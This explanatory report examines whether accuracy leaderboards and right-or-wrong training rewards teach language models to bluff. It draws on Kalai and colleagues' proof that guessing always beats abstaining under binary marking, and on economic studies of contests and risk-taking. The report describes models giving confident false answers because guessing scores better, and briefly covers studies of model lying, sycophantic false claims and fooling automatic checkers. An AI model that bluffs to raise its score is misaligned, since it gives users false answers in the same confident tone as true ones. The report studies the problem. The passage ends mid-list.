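# Do accuracy leaderboards and right-or-wrong rewards teach AI models to bluff?

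## What counts as bluffing, and how models are scored and trained

Large language models power chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They learn to predict how a text continues, and they answer factual questions the same way. Sometimes the answer is fluent, specific and false, which researchers usually call a hallucination. One explanation for why hallucinations persist is the way models are scored and trained. Developers compare models by how many test questions they get right, and often train them with a reward for right answers alone, so a model that guesses when it lacks the answer does better than one that responds "I don't know". Economists have found that people also often take bad gambles when an employer or a contest pays them by rank, or pays only those who reach a threshold. How similar the two phenomena are is an open question.

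Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai was born in autumn. A model that doesn't know the date can guess, or it can abstain (decline to answer, for example by saying "I don't know"). On a test that counts only right answers, a guess has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, while abstaining always scores zero (OpenAI, *Why language models hallucinate*, 2025).

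### Bluffs, mistakes and lies

From here on, a bluff means a specific answer given as if known when the model's own chance of being right is low. Kalai and colleagues take the word from written exams, where students hand in plausible answers they have little confidence in. They note that bluffs tend to be precise, such as "September 30" where "sometime in autumn" would be safer. The model's chance of being right is judged from its own behavior, such as how much its answers vary when someone repeats the question, or what probability it gives them. Three different dates in three tries are a fairly strong sign that the chance is low, since at most one of them can be right. "Low" has no fixed cut-off, but any marking scheme implies one, as the arithmetic below shows.

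A bluff can also be correct. In *On Bullshit*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt (1988) held that human bluffing, unlike lying, is a matter of fakery rather than falsity. Even a perfect copy can be counterfeit because of how someone made it. Similarly, a model that picks blindly among four options will be right a quarter of the time, so counting only wrong answers misses a quarter of its bluffs.

An honest mistake looks the same as a bluff. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of confident error by rewording the question without adding hints. If some rewording produces the right answer, they infer that the model had access to the knowledge but misapplied it. They compare this to people who answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know it was Noah. If no rewording produces either the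 right answer or an admission of doubt, the knowledge is probably missing or out of reach, and they call the error a confabulation.

Bluffs should mostly turn up among the confabulations, but the two categories don't match exactly. A model that has learned a falsehood can give the same wrong answer consistently and with high confidence, which is a mistake rather than a bluff. *HACK* (2025) documents errors that models make with high certainty even though they have learned the correct fact. Those aren't bluffs either, and rewarding models for admitting doubt would do little to prevent them, because the models register no doubt.

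*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter standard for deliberate deception. It defines lying as making a statement that differs from what one believes, with the intent that the listener accept it. The benchmark first gives a model a prompt that creates a reason to misstate a fact, then asks about the same fact neutrally, several times, to establish what the model "believes". If the first statement contradicts that belief, it counts as a lie. The three birthdays would not count as lies, because the model has no stable belief about the date for them to contradict.

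Text alone doesn't reveal intent. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a model telling a user that a supplement has strong clinical evidence behind it. The model might produce that same sentence as a plausible completion without knowing the evidence, to agree with what the user seems to think because training rewarded agreement, or to advance a goal that the user's false belief would serve. The paper calls all three deception because its definition doesn't require intent. This report uses "bluff" without implying intent and reserves "deception" for cases where there is evidence of intent.

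*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) uses "bluff" differently, to mean a verdict that an automatic checker cannot verify and that therefore always earns a reward, such as calling a buggy program correct. The answers discussed here are mostly ones that a checker can mark, and a guess may well earn nothing.

### How a score reaches the model

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks with a rule for marking them. The usual rule is binary marking, which gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong answer or an abstention. The question may be multiple choice, a mathematics problem with one final answer, or a programming task where the code passes or fails its tests. Of ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". A leaderboard ranks models by these scores, commonly by accuracy, the share of questions answered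 correctly.

Scoring a model does not by itself change it. OpenAI acknowledges in its post on the subject that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". Scores can affect a model in two ways.

One way accuracy scores can encourage bluffing is through developers' choices. A developer builds several candidate versions of a model, tests them, and keeps the one that scores best. If one version abstains when unsure and another is identical except that it guesses, the one that guesses has the higher accuracy and is kept. This can happen even if no version has any representation of the test or its rules. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that scores influence development well before the final choice of model, since developers also use them to choose data, architectures and algorithms. The strength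 of this effect depends on how closely developers follow accuracy scores, and they are free to consider other things.

The other route is to train the model on the score itself. A model first learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text, which is called pretraining. Post-training then turns it into a useful assistant, partly through reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, each answer receives a reward, and an algorithm makes the well-rewarded answers more likely. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward comes from an automatic check of the final answer. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name, for a scheme that gives a fixed reward if the answer is verifiably correct and 0 otherwise. The method suits mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer, and *PaperGym* (2026) describes it as the dominant form of post-training for reasoning.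 *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, treats it as a complement to training on human judgments, which developers still need for tasks without a checkable answer.

GRPO (group relative policy optimization) is a common algorithm for this kind of training. It samples a group of answers to the same question, compares each answer's reward with the group's average, and trains the model to make the above-average answers more likely. Older methods train a second network to estimate what reward to expect, but GRPO uses the group average instead. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) reports that this roughly halves the memory and computation needed for training.

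The reward in such training usually doesn't distinguish a wrong answer from an abstention, or a lucky guess from a confident right answer (Damani, Puri and colleagues, *Beyond Binary Rewards*, 2025). Some developers set the lower reward at −1 instead of 0, a choice that *F-GRPO* (2026) lists as typical. The incentive to bluff depends on the gap between the rewards for a wrong answer and an abstention, and that gap is still zero if every response other than a correct one gets −1.

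### When answering pays

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $L$ points. Call $L$ the error penalty. A model whose chance of being right is $p$ can expect, if it answers,

$$p - (1-p)L.$$

Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero. Collecting the terms in $p$ gives $p(1+L) > L$, or

$$p > t = \frac{L}{1+L}.$$

The quantity $t$ is the answering threshold. Binary marking has no penalty ($L = 0$), so the threshold is 0. Answering is then worthwhile with any chance of being right, and abstaining is never the best response. The threshold is 0.5 with a penalty of 1 point, 0.75 with a penalty of 3, and 0.9 with a penalty of 9.

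Bottman and Oblomkov call this Chow's rule, after a 1970 paper on when a recognition system should reject an input. Exam boards have long used the same idea, and Kalai and colleagues cite India's JEE and the SAT in earlier years among their examples. A marker can get the same effect by giving partial credit for abstaining. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention 0.75, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 75%, the same threshold as with a penalty of 3 for wrong answers.

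A threshold can guide test-takers only if they are told what it is. Kalai and colleagues use the term "open rubric" for a question that includes its own marking rule, stating how errors and abstentions will be scored. Without that rule, a model can't tell whether the marker wants its best guess or only answers it is nearly sure of.

Suppose two models take a 100-question test. Both always answer the same 60 questions correctly, and on the other 40 each has a 25% chance of being right, the same as picking at random among four options. One model guesses on those 40 and the other abstains. On average, the guesser gets 10 of them right and 30 wrong, so its expected score is $70 - 30L$, while the abstainer scores 60 whatever the penalty $L$.

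| Error penalty $L$ | Threshold $t$ | Guesser's expected score | Abstainer's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (binary marking) | 0 | 70 | 60 |
| 1/3 | 0.25 | 60 | 60 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 40 | 60 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −20 | 60 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −200 | 60 |

Under binary marking, the guesser scores ten points more than the abstainer, though it has no more knowledge. With a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, it scores twenty points less. The two tie when the penalty is a third of a point, because the confidence threshold for answering then equals the guesser's 25% chance of being right on the guessed questions. Someone who relied on the guesser would have received 30 false answers, in the same tone as the 60 answers it didn't guess.

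The example assumes that each model can tell which questions it knows. That ability is related to calibration, which is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. A badly calibrated model may answer when it should abstain, even under a sensible penalty. If it estimates its chance of being right at 80% when the true figure is 25%, it will answer under a one-point penalty and lose half a point per question on average. Developers can score confidence directly with a proper scoring rule, which gives the best expected score when the stated confidence equals the true probability of being right. The usual example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong).

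A well-calibrated model can still give wrong answers instead of declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model could be wrong every time and have no calibration error, as long as it attached 0% confidence to each answer.

### Free guesses and losing gambles

The threshold rule assumes a test-taker who cares only about the expected score. Economists call such a person risk-neutral, meaning that they value a sure 5 points and a coin flip between 0 and 10 equally. A risk-seeking person prefers the gamble when the expected values are equal, and might even take a coin flip between 0 and 9 over a sure 5.

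People can behave this way without liking risk, because of how they are paid. A convex payoff rises faster the higher the result, so spreading out results raises the expected reward for the same average result. Suppose the prize in dollars is the square of the score. A sure 5 points brings $25, while a coin flip between 0 and 9 points brings $0 or $81, an average of $40.50. The gamble lowers the expected score from 5 to 4.5 but raises the expected pay, so someone who is risk-neutral about money will take it.

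A rank-based payoff, which depends on finishing position rather than the score itself, can have the same effect. Suppose two contestants compete for a single prize that goes to the higher score, and each right answer earns a point while each error loses one. One contestant has finished, and the other is a point behind with one question left and a 25% chance of getting it right. Answering loses half a point on average, but it gives the contestant a 25% chance of tying and sharing the prize, while abstaining loses the prize for certain. If that contestant were a point ahead instead, the same payoff would be a reason to leave the question blank.

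Rank-based rewards encourage guessing through a different mechanism from the one in the 100-question test. Under binary marking, a wrong answer scores zero, the same as an abstention, so even a cautious test-taker with no rivals should guess. Rank-based rewards can make a gamble attractive even when it risks losing points or lowers the expected score. The difference matters for remedies, because a penalty that makes guessing lower the expected score will stop a risk-neutral test-taker but may not stop a contestant who is behind.

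There are three views on where bluffing comes from. The economic view is that contests and all-or-nothing pay push people into gambles that lower their expected result, and that competing for the top of a leaderboard should do the same to AI models and their developers. Kalai and colleagues argue that accuracy scoring rewards guessing even without competition, because a wrong answer is penalized no more than saying "I don't know." The third view is that scoring explains only part of the problem, since models also give false answers because of gaps left by pretraining and misplaced confidence, and that better scoring would leave much of that in place.

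## The economic case that contests and all-or-nothing pay make people gamble

Suppose a company pays a worker a bonus only if her project earns more than 120. A safe project would earn 100 for certain. A risky one would earn 150 with probability 0.4 and 20 otherwise, an average of 72. The company would prefer the safe project, but only the risky one can earn her the bonus. So she takes the risky project, which earns the company 28 less on average.

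She would choose this way even if she didn't like risk, because a project that earns 20 leaves her with the same pay as one that earns 100. Her choice depends on where the bar is. If the safe project earned 130, she would be sure of her bonus, and she would turn down a risky project that earned 1,000 half the time and nothing otherwise, although it would earn far more on average. All-or-nothing pay encourages people to gamble when they expect to miss the bar and to be too cautious when they expect to clear it.

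### Convex pay and limited liability

Let $w(x)$ be what someone earns for a result $x$. If $w$ is convex, a standard result called Jensen's inequality gives

$$E[w(X)] \ge w(E[X]).$$

Under convex pay, such as the earlier prize equal to the square of the score, an uncertain result $X$ pays at least as much on average as a sure result equal to its mean. If pay rises in a straight line, the two pay the same on average, so only the average result matters. The threshold bonus is flat, then jumps, then is flat again, so it works like convex pay for someone who starts below the bar.

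Limited liability, a cap on how much someone can lose, is a common reason for pay to be convex. Suppose a manager receives 10% of whatever a project earns above 100 and owes nothing if it earns less. The safe project pays her nothing. The risky one pays her 5 with probability 0.4, or 2 on average, so she takes it. If she also had to repay 10% of any shortfall, she would lose 8 with probability 0.6. The risky project would then cost her 2.8 on average, and she would choose the safe one. According to Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel's *Rankings and Risk-Taking in the Finance Industry* (2016), Rajan argued in 2006 that finance industry contracts with a large upside and a limited downside give people a reason to take risks.

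Managers of a failing firm can face the same incentive. They may take an unfavorable gamble because it is the firm's only chance of avoiding bankruptcy, which economists call "gambling for resurrection." Binary marking similarly limits the downside of a guess, since a wrong answer scores no lower than a blank.

### When only the ranking counts

In a contest, a worker's pay also depends on how a rival does. Lazear and Rosen (1981) wrote the founding paper on rank-order pay, and they favored it. In their model, a worker's result depends on effort and luck, and the worker with the better result gets the larger prize. An employer who sets the prizes correctly can get the efficient amount of effort from risk-neutral workers. Embrey, Seel and Reiss (2024) point out in *Gambling in risk-taking contests* that contests are also simple and work even where nobody can verify exactly how well each person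 did.

Workers in that model can't choose how much luck matters, but in Hvide's (2002) version they can. As Seel and Strack summarize it in *Gambling in Contests* (2012), raising one's average result takes effort, but widening the spread of results doesn't. Both contestants then choose as much spread as they can and make little effort, because with enough noise in the results, effort hardly affects who wins. *Peer Information and Risk-taking under Competitive and Non-competitive Pay Schemes* (Brookins, Brown and Ryvkin, 2016) describes a laboratory test by Nieken (2010) in which participants did make less effort when results were noisier but didn't choose the highest risk available.

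Seel and Strack study risk without effort. Their model resembles an online casino tournament in which players buy chips for a fixed fee and gamble with them, and the one who ends with the most wins a prize. Each of $n$ players starts with $x_0$ chips. A player's pile then changes at random, with an average change of $\mu$ per unit of time (the drift) and a volatility of $\sigma$. Players can't see each other's piles. They can stop at any time and must stop if they reach zero.

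If the drift is negative, players lose chips on average as they play, so the group would keep the most chips if everyone stopped immediately. But if all the others stop at 100, a player does better by continuing until their pile reaches 101 or zero. With a fair gamble, they reach 101 about 99% of the time and win outright instead of drawing lots for the prize. A slightly unfavorable gamble barely changes those odds, so everyone stopping immediately can't be an equilibrium.

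In equilibrium, players spread their stopping points over a range so that nobody gains by stopping earlier or later. Let $u(x)$ be the chance of winning for a player who stops at $x$. Since the player must be indifferent between stopping and going on, the expected change in $u$ over the next instant has to be zero:

$$\mu u'(x) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}u''(x) = 0.$$

The solutions have the form $u(x) = \alpha + \beta e^{-2\mu x/\sigma^2}$, and two facts fix the constants. A player with no chips never wins, so $u(0) = 0$. And since the players are identical, each wins with probability $1/n$, including one who stops immediately, so $u(x_0) = 1/n$. This gives

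$$u(x) = \frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{e^{-2\mu x/\sigma^2}-1}{e^{-2\mu x_0/\sigma^2}-1},$$

up to the point where it reaches 1. To win with $x$ chips, a player must beat $n-1$ rivals. If $F(x)$ is the probability that one rival finishes with $x$ or fewer, then $u(x) = F(x)^{n-1}$, and so $F(x) = u(x)^{1/(n-1)}$.

With a fair gamble ($\mu = 0$), the formula simplifies to

$$F(x) = \left(\frac{x}{n x_0}\right)^{1/(n-1)}.$$

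Two players who start with 100 chips each will finish anywhere between 0 and 200, with every value equally likely. With ten players, the range extends to 1,000, and half of them finish with fewer than two chips. The average is still 100 because the gamble is fair, but the added competition leaves a few players with large piles and many with almost nothing.

The derivation doesn't depend on the players' attitude to risk. With a single prize, players can only win or lose, so they all maximize their chance of winning and gamble equally, however cautious they are. Seel and Strack note that linear pay for absolute results would remove the incentive to gamble.

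They also find that the total loss is largest when the gamble is only slightly unfavorable, because players quickly quit a very bad gamble but keep playing a mildly bad one for a long time. In the published version, *Gambling in contests* (2013), they describe the worst case as an intermediate negative drift.

Contests with gambling aren't always wasteful, though. In *Gambling in Contests*, Ryvkin and colleagues (2022) consider a winner-take-all contest in which people also choose how hard to work. Without gambling, contestants vary their effort at random so that rivals can't predict it, which is inefficient when each extra unit of effort is harder than the last. If they can gamble with their results instead, effort and earnings can both go up. The harm in Seel and Strack's model comes from gambles that lose on average and from the absence of any useful effort.

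### Gambling from behind and protecting a lead

So far the players have started with equal numbers of chips. Seel and Strack show that if one starts with 50 and the other with 100, the weaker player gambles until they either go bankrupt or reach 100, and from 100 they play as the leader does. If the gamble is fair, the weaker player goes bankrupt half the time before catching up. The leader also gambles, but less than the weaker player.

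Whether leaders should play safe depends on how far ahead they are. In a model by Anderson and Cabral (2007), which Seel and Strack also describe, two rivals can see each other's results and change their level of risk at any time. Both take the risky option until one is far enough ahead, and then the leader switches to the safe option. *Competition and Risk-Taking* (Gürtler, Struth and Thon, 2022) allows for more than two contestants. Each chooses how fast to work. Working faster produces more output but also more mistakes, which cancel the gain on average, so speed affects only the spread of results. Contestants who trail always work faster than the efficient pace. The model's prediction for leaders is ambiguous, partly because a leader may have other leaders to beat. The contest also becomes riskier when it has more contestants and when they are closer together.

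Leaders also have reason to take risks if everyone's luck depends on the same thing. Imagine two fund managers who can either hold cash or buy the same share index. The manager who is behind can only catch up by holding something different from the leader. If the leader expects the rival to buy the index, buying it too preserves the lead whether the index rises or falls. Nieken and Sliwka (2010) studied such contests in theory and in the laboratory. Two contestants chose between high and low risk, and in some rounds one of them had a head start. Embrey and colleagues report that contestants who were behind tended to take more risk, as predicted. But Brookins and colleagues, describing the same study, note that the pattern is less simple when the contestants' luck is correlated.

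The number and size of the prizes affect both how much people gamble and what kind of gamble they want. With one prize for ten contestants, the best gamble is a long shot that usually fails but occasionally produces an outstanding result. Statisticians call this pattern positive skew. With nine prizes for ten contestants, the aim is to avoid coming last, so contestants should prefer negative skew, where results are usually decent but there is a small chance of disaster. Fang, Ke and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Winning ways* by letting participants choose any distribution of results with a fixed average. Participants chose positive skew under highly convex prizes, where most of the money goes to the very top, and negative skew under concave prizes. Making the prizes more convex, or having more people compete for the same prizes, increased both risk and skew.

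Because the average was fixed, their participants gave up nothing by gambling. The experiment is good evidence that prizes affect risk-taking, but it doesn't measure how much people will give up for a better chance of winning.

### Whether the contest causes the gambling

Embrey and colleagues tested Seel and Strack's model directly with 240 students at Maastricht University. Each student watched a number that started at 15 and moved up or down by one every quarter of a second, for up to 90 seconds. The number was more likely to fall than to rise, and the size of that difference varied between three groups of students. A student could stop the number at any time, and had to stop if it reached zero. In the contest rounds, students competed in pairs, and the one who stopped at the higher number won €1.50.

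The same students also played rounds without a rival, in which their chance of winning the €1.50 was their final number divided by 30. Each point added the same amount to that chance, so the best policy was to stop immediately. In both kinds of round, the chance of winning was 50% if everyone stopped immediately. The results below come from the last five rounds of each kind, when the students had had time to learn.

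| Chance of moving up at each step | Did not stop at once, contest | Did not stop at once, no contest | Average final number, contest (predicted) | Average final number, no contest (predicted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49.6% | 95.5% | 94.8% | 14.69 (14.54) | 14.24 (15) |
| 47% | 82.0% | 79.2% | 12.86 (13.71) | 12.73 (15) |
| 33.8% | 26.2% | 36.2% | 14.70 (14.53) | 14.36 (15) |

In the contest, most students gambled when the odds were only mildly bad, and they lost the most at the middle level, as the theory predicted. But they gambled nearly as much when they had no rival and no reason to gamble. At the worst odds, they did slightly better in the contest than outside it, by 0.34 points on average. Embrey and colleagues suggest that people have some intrinsic urge to play on, and that contest incentives might even crowd it out.

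This is the most awkward result for the economic case, because the test was built to match the model. If Embrey and colleagues had run only the contest, they would have concluded that it caused gambling that the students would have done anyway. There is weak evidence of a contest effect at the middle level of odds. Students who played the contest first were 12.5 percentage points more likely to gamble in it than in the later rounds without a rival, but students who played in the opposite order showed no such difference.

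Other experiments found that people take more risk as contests become more competitive, even when the extra risk doesn't help them win. Eriksen and Kvaløy (2015), in *No guts, no glory*, gave 192 students at the University of Stavanger 100 tokens at the start of each of 15 rounds. Students could bet any number of tokens on a lottery that paid four times the bet with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. In each group of four, whoever ended the round with the most tokens won 100 kroner.

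A student's best strategy is to bet nothing, whatever the others do. If the other three all bet, a student who doesn't will win the prize whenever all three lose their bets, which happens 51% of the time ($0.8^3$). A student who bets heavily usually has to win the lottery to get the prize, and the chance of that is only 20%. If nobody bets, each student has a 25% chance of the prize.

Most students bet anyway. The average bet was 17.8 tokens in groups of two and 36.7 in groups of four. It rose to 50.5 when students in groups of four also learned how many tokens the previous winner had finished with. In that version, 93% of students bet something in the first round. Raising the lottery's payout from four to ten times the bet made almost no difference (an average bet of 52.1), so the students weren't simply trying to collect tokens.

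The effect of competition also grew with experience. In the first round, neither the larger group nor news of the winner had a statistically significant effect on bets by itself, but the two together did. By the last round, the share of students who bet nothing had risen from 35% to 75% in groups of two, but only from 20% to 28% in groups of four without news of the winner. Students who heard about winners bet more after a winner finished with a large total, but were more likely to bet nothing after a winner finished with exactly 100. Because the news covered only winners, students could hear about large totals from successful gambles but not about the gambles that failed.

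Eriksen and Kvaløy suspect that people follow a rule of thumb that winning requires risk. If so, contests can make people gamble even when a contestant who weighed the odds would not. All their students were in contests, though, so the experiment shows the effect of more rivals and more news, but not how the same students would have bet without a contest.

*The effect of competition on risk taking in contests* (Spadoni and Potters, 2018) also varied the number of players, from two to eight. In some contests the best performer always won, while in others a better performance only improved the odds of winning. Risk-taking rose most when there were many players and the contest was highly sensitive to performance. This fits the theory fairly well, since a long shot is most valuable when only the best performance wins.

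### Competition that makes people more careful

An experiment by Brookins and colleagues is the clearest challenge to the idea that competitive pay by itself makes people take risks. They asked students at Florida State University to imagine being financial analysts who had to choose between making many forecasts and making accurate ones. Each student saw 15 face-down cards, turned over between 5 and 15 of them, and guessed whether most of the 15 were red or green. Students could turn over 100 cards in each block of rounds, enough for up to 20 hasty guesses or about seven careful ones. Their score was the number of right guesses minus wrong ones.

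Some students earned $1.50 per point. Others competed in groups of five, where the top scorer earned $2.50 per point, the bottom scorer $0.50, and the other three $1.50. Students learned the other members' strategies, their scores, both, or neither. With no information about the others, students in the contest took significantly less risk than those on ordinary pay. With information, the contest led to more risk than ordinary pay. *Evidence Gathering under Competitive and Noncompetitive Rewards* (Brookins, Brown and Ryvkin, 2024), a rewritten version covering 400 students, states the first finding more cautiously, saying that competitive rewards "can be associated with" more careful behavior. Under competitive pay, students became less careful only when they learned both the strategies and the scores of the others.

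The design limits what this implies about losing gambles, because guessing early raised the expected score. A guess after five cards is right about 71% of the time, so 20 such guesses have an expected score of about 8.3, while turning over all 15 cards each time earns between 6 and 7. Students who took less risk in the contest therefore gave up points for safety, which is the reverse of the worker who takes a risky project and loses her company money.

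The other is that the bottom scorer lost as much per point as the top scorer gained, so contestants had as much reason to avoid a terrible score as to pursue an excellent one. Fang and colleagues would predict fewer long shots here than in a winner-take-all contest. That may explain why competition didn't raise risk-taking in general, but not why information about rivals reversed the result. Brookins and colleagues calculate that a risk-neutral student should turn over five cards under either kind of pay, and a very risk-averse one all 15, so the theory gives little reason to expect the two pay schemes to produce different results. The experiment does show that people may respond differently to a ranking they can see than to one they can't.

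Competition may also leave people more cautious afterward. In *Competition and Subsequent Risk-Taking Behaviour*, Filippin and Gioia (2017) varied the level of competition while keeping monetary incentives equivalent, then measured risk-taking. Competition made participants more risk-averse, especially men, though not significantly so. This doesn't contradict contest theory, which concerns choices made while a prize is still at stake, but it does count against the looser idea that competing makes people more willing to take risks in general.

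### Rankings without prize money

A ranking can change behavior even when no money depends on it. Kirchler and colleagues had 204 finance professionals divide their wealth between a safe asset and a risky one over eight periods. They used 20 years of German market data to set the safe asset's return at 1.5% per period and the risky asset's at 3.6% on average, with a standard deviation of 15.9%. Participants started with €90, could borrow to invest up to twice their wealth in the risky asset, and had a one-in-five chance of receiving their final wealth in cash.

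Some professionals played without seeing how anyone else was doing. Others saw an anonymous table after each period that ranked them in a group of six but didn't affect their pay. Those who saw the table took more risk on average, and those near the bottom took the most. In another version, below-average performers earned nothing and the rest were paid by rank. This didn't increase risk-taking any more than the unpaid table had. A comparison group of 432 students didn't respond to the table.

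The version published in 2018 expanded the sample to 657 professionals. According to Embrey and colleagues' summary of it, professionals took more risk both when they saw a ranking and when their pay depended on it, while students took more risk only when their pay depended on it.

The same team later found that students do respond to rankings when their reputation is at stake. In *Social Motives and Risk-Taking in Investment Decisions* (Lindner, Kirchler and colleagues, 2021), they told participants from the start that they would publicly announce the winner or the loser of each group. Students then took more risk on average, and those who had fallen behind took more than those who were ahead. Professionals reacted little to the announcement, probably because the private ranking already mattered to them. The study covered 864 students and 330 professionals, but it reused the earlier study's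 data for the groups without an announcement, so it extends that work rather than independently replicating it.

In all these experiments the risky asset also had the higher average return, so professionals who moved money into it took more risk but could expect to earn more. The results are good evidence that rankings affect people who care about relative performance, and weaker evidence that rankings lead them to accept bets that lose money on average. Kirchler and colleagues acknowledge that an employer who wants more risk-taking could see the effect as a benefit.

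### Mutual funds, weightlifters and biathletes

Mutual funds are the classic case outside the laboratory. Investors put disproportionately more money into the top-ranked funds, so managers whose funds are behind have a reason to take risks: they can attract more new money by catching up than they would lose by falling further back. Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996) found that managers who were below the industry average at mid-year made their funds more volatile in the second half.

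Taylor (2003) found the opposite. As Brookins and colleagues describe it, leading fund managers took more risk when they faced interim reviews, and trailing managers took less. One possible reason, as with the share index above, is that a leader who expects rivals to take a market-wide risk can protect the lead by taking it too. Both results suggest that rankings can affect how much risk managers take, but they differ on which managers gamble. It's also hard to identify the motive from fund data. Kirchler and colleagues note that the managers Brown, Harlow and Starks studied may have been chasing money or protecting their self-image.

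Risk-taking is easier to observe in sport. A weightlifter announces a weight before trying to lift it, so researchers can separate the risk an athlete chose from how well the athlete did. Genakos and Pagliero (2012) used this to study how interim rank affected the choice of weight in the Olympic Games and the World and European Championships between 1990 and 2006. Gürtler and colleagues list their study among several in which trailing athletes chose riskier strategies.

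Nishihata and Otani (2024), in *Reference Points, Risk-Taking Behavior, and Competitive Outcomes in Sequential Settings*, examined bench press competitions using a much larger archive, with about 176,000 lifters in its biggest category. Pressure from rivals ranked above or below them led lifters to attempt heavier weights. Lifters trying to overtake someone failed more often, particularly on the third and last attempt, while those defending their rank succeeded slightly more often. These were amateur events without prize money, so the rank itself must have been a large part of the motive.

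In Nishihata and Otani's simulations without rivals, many lifters chose lighter weights but still succeeded less often, because competition had been helping them perform. A contest can therefore lead people to take more risk and also to perform better, and a study of failed lifts alone would miss the second effect.

Gürtler and colleagues tested their model on biathlon, in which athletes ski several laps and stop to shoot at targets in between. Skiing hard just before shooting gains time but leads to more missed shots, and each miss brings a penalty. Athletes skied the stretch before the final shooting faster when more rivals were close by and when the gaps to the athletes ahead and behind were smaller. Their attitudes to risk, as measured by a survey, didn't explain the pattern. Skiing near someone may be easier than skiing alone, which could also explain the faster skiing, and skiing faster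 isn't necessarily a losing gamble. Still, the finding matches the laboratory evidence that risk-taking rises with the number and closeness of rivals.

### When to expect the same from AI

This evidence supports the claim that people have a reason to take gambles that lower their expected result when a bad outcome leaves them little worse off than a mediocre one. That is narrower than the claim that competition makes people gamble. A ranking, a bonus threshold or a cap on losses can create that situation. For an AI model, the matching comparison is between the score for a wrong answer and the score for abstaining. The training reward and the leaderboard can treat these differently, so the comparison has to be made for each.

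A ranking adds a further incentive to gamble only if luck can change the order. A small gamble won't help a contestant who is far behind, and one who is far ahead doesn't need to gamble. So the incentive should be strongest when competitors are close together and most of the reward goes to the top. It should be weaker, or reverse, when the penalty for coming last is as large as the reward for coming first.

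The incentive also matters only if someone can respond to it. The people in these studies knew they had rivals, and several of the effects depended on what they could see of those rivals. A language model answering a test question ordinarily sees no rivals and has no prize to win. The developer is more like the fund manager or weightlifter, because it sees the leaderboard and has something to win. Selection or training by the developer could still make the model behave as if it were competing, without any wish to win.

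The students in Maastricht gambled in a contest about as much as theory predicted, but they gambled almost as much without one. Similarly, frequent guessing by a top-ranked model doesn't show that the ranking caused it. A fair test would keep the model and the questions the same and change only the reward, so that an existing habit of guessing isn't mistaken for an effect of the ranking.

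## The case that accuracy scoring rewards guessing

Unlike a contestant who gambles to catch up, a model that guesses on an accuracy test can't lose points. Adam Tauman Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang put this at the center of their explanation for why models keep bluffing. They published it as a preprint in September 2025 and, with new experiments, in *Nature* in April 2026.

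Kalai and colleagues use their argument about scoring to explain why false answers persist after pretraining. Pretraining leaves a model prone to some plausible falsehoods for statistical reasons, and developers have many techniques for reducing them afterward. But a technique that makes the model abstain when unsure also eliminates some lucky guesses, which lowers its accuracy. Kalai and colleagues argue that this discourages developers from adopting such techniques, even if everyone involved would like fewer false answers. They write in the preprint that models are always in "test-taking" mode, whereas students, who take similar exams, also learn outside school that being confidently wrong has bad consequences.

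OpenAI has a stake in this explanation. Kalai and two of his coauthors work or have worked there, according to the disclosures in *Nature*, and only Vempala, of Georgia Tech, declares no competing interests. Under this explanation, much of the blame falls on the people who design tests and run leaderboards, which suits a company that sells models. Kalai and Zhang also chose the benchmarks for the review below, and the SimpleQA comparison makes a newer OpenAI model look better than plain accuracy does. None of this affects the proof, which anyone can check, and the code for the experiments is public.

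### Why some guess always beats abstaining

Take a single question. There is a finite number of plausible responses, and some of them are abstentions. A marking key $g$ gives each response $r$ a score $g(r)$ of 1 or 0. At least one response earns 1, and every abstention earns 0. The test-taker doesn't know the key but has beliefs about it, meaning that they assign a probability to each key that might be the real one. Observation 1 in both versions of the paper states that, whatever those beliefs are, abstaining never has the highest expected score. The proof takes five steps:

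1. Since a response scores either 1 or 0, its expected score is the probability that the key marks it correct.
2. An abstention scores 0 under every key, so its expected score is 0.
3. Every key marks at least one answer correct. The probabilities of being correct, added up over all the answers, must therefore come to at least 1:

$$\sum_r \Pr[g(r)=1] \;\ge\; \Pr[\text{some } r \text{ has } g(r)=1] = 1.$$

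4. If there are $n$ possible answers, they can't all have a probability below $1/n$, or the total would be less than 1. At least one answer therefore has a probability of $1/n$ or more.
5. That answer has a higher expected score than any abstention.

Kalai and colleagues call the proof trivial, but it holds no matter how cautious, well informed or well calibrated the test-taker is. It also applies to models that search the web, since guessing still raises the expected score whenever the search leaves the model unsure of the answer.

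The proof does rely on some assumptions about the test and about what the test-taker wants:

- **Abstaining scores zero.** This fails on some tests. One question in BBQ, a test of social bias, describes a Christian and a Muslim running from a bombing and asks who probably planted the bomb. The correct answer is that nobody can tell.
- **A wrong answer also scores zero.** With an error penalty, abstaining can be the better choice, as the threshold rule showed.
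- **The key marks some answer correct.** A question with a false premise may have no correct answer except to point that out.
- **The number of plausible responses is finite.** This is harmless in practice, because responses have limited length.
- **The test-taker knows that marking is binary.** The preprint states this assumption outright, but most benchmarks don't tell the model how they will mark it.
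- **Only the expected score matters.** The test-taker ignores the time an answer takes and any harm to someone who believes a false one.

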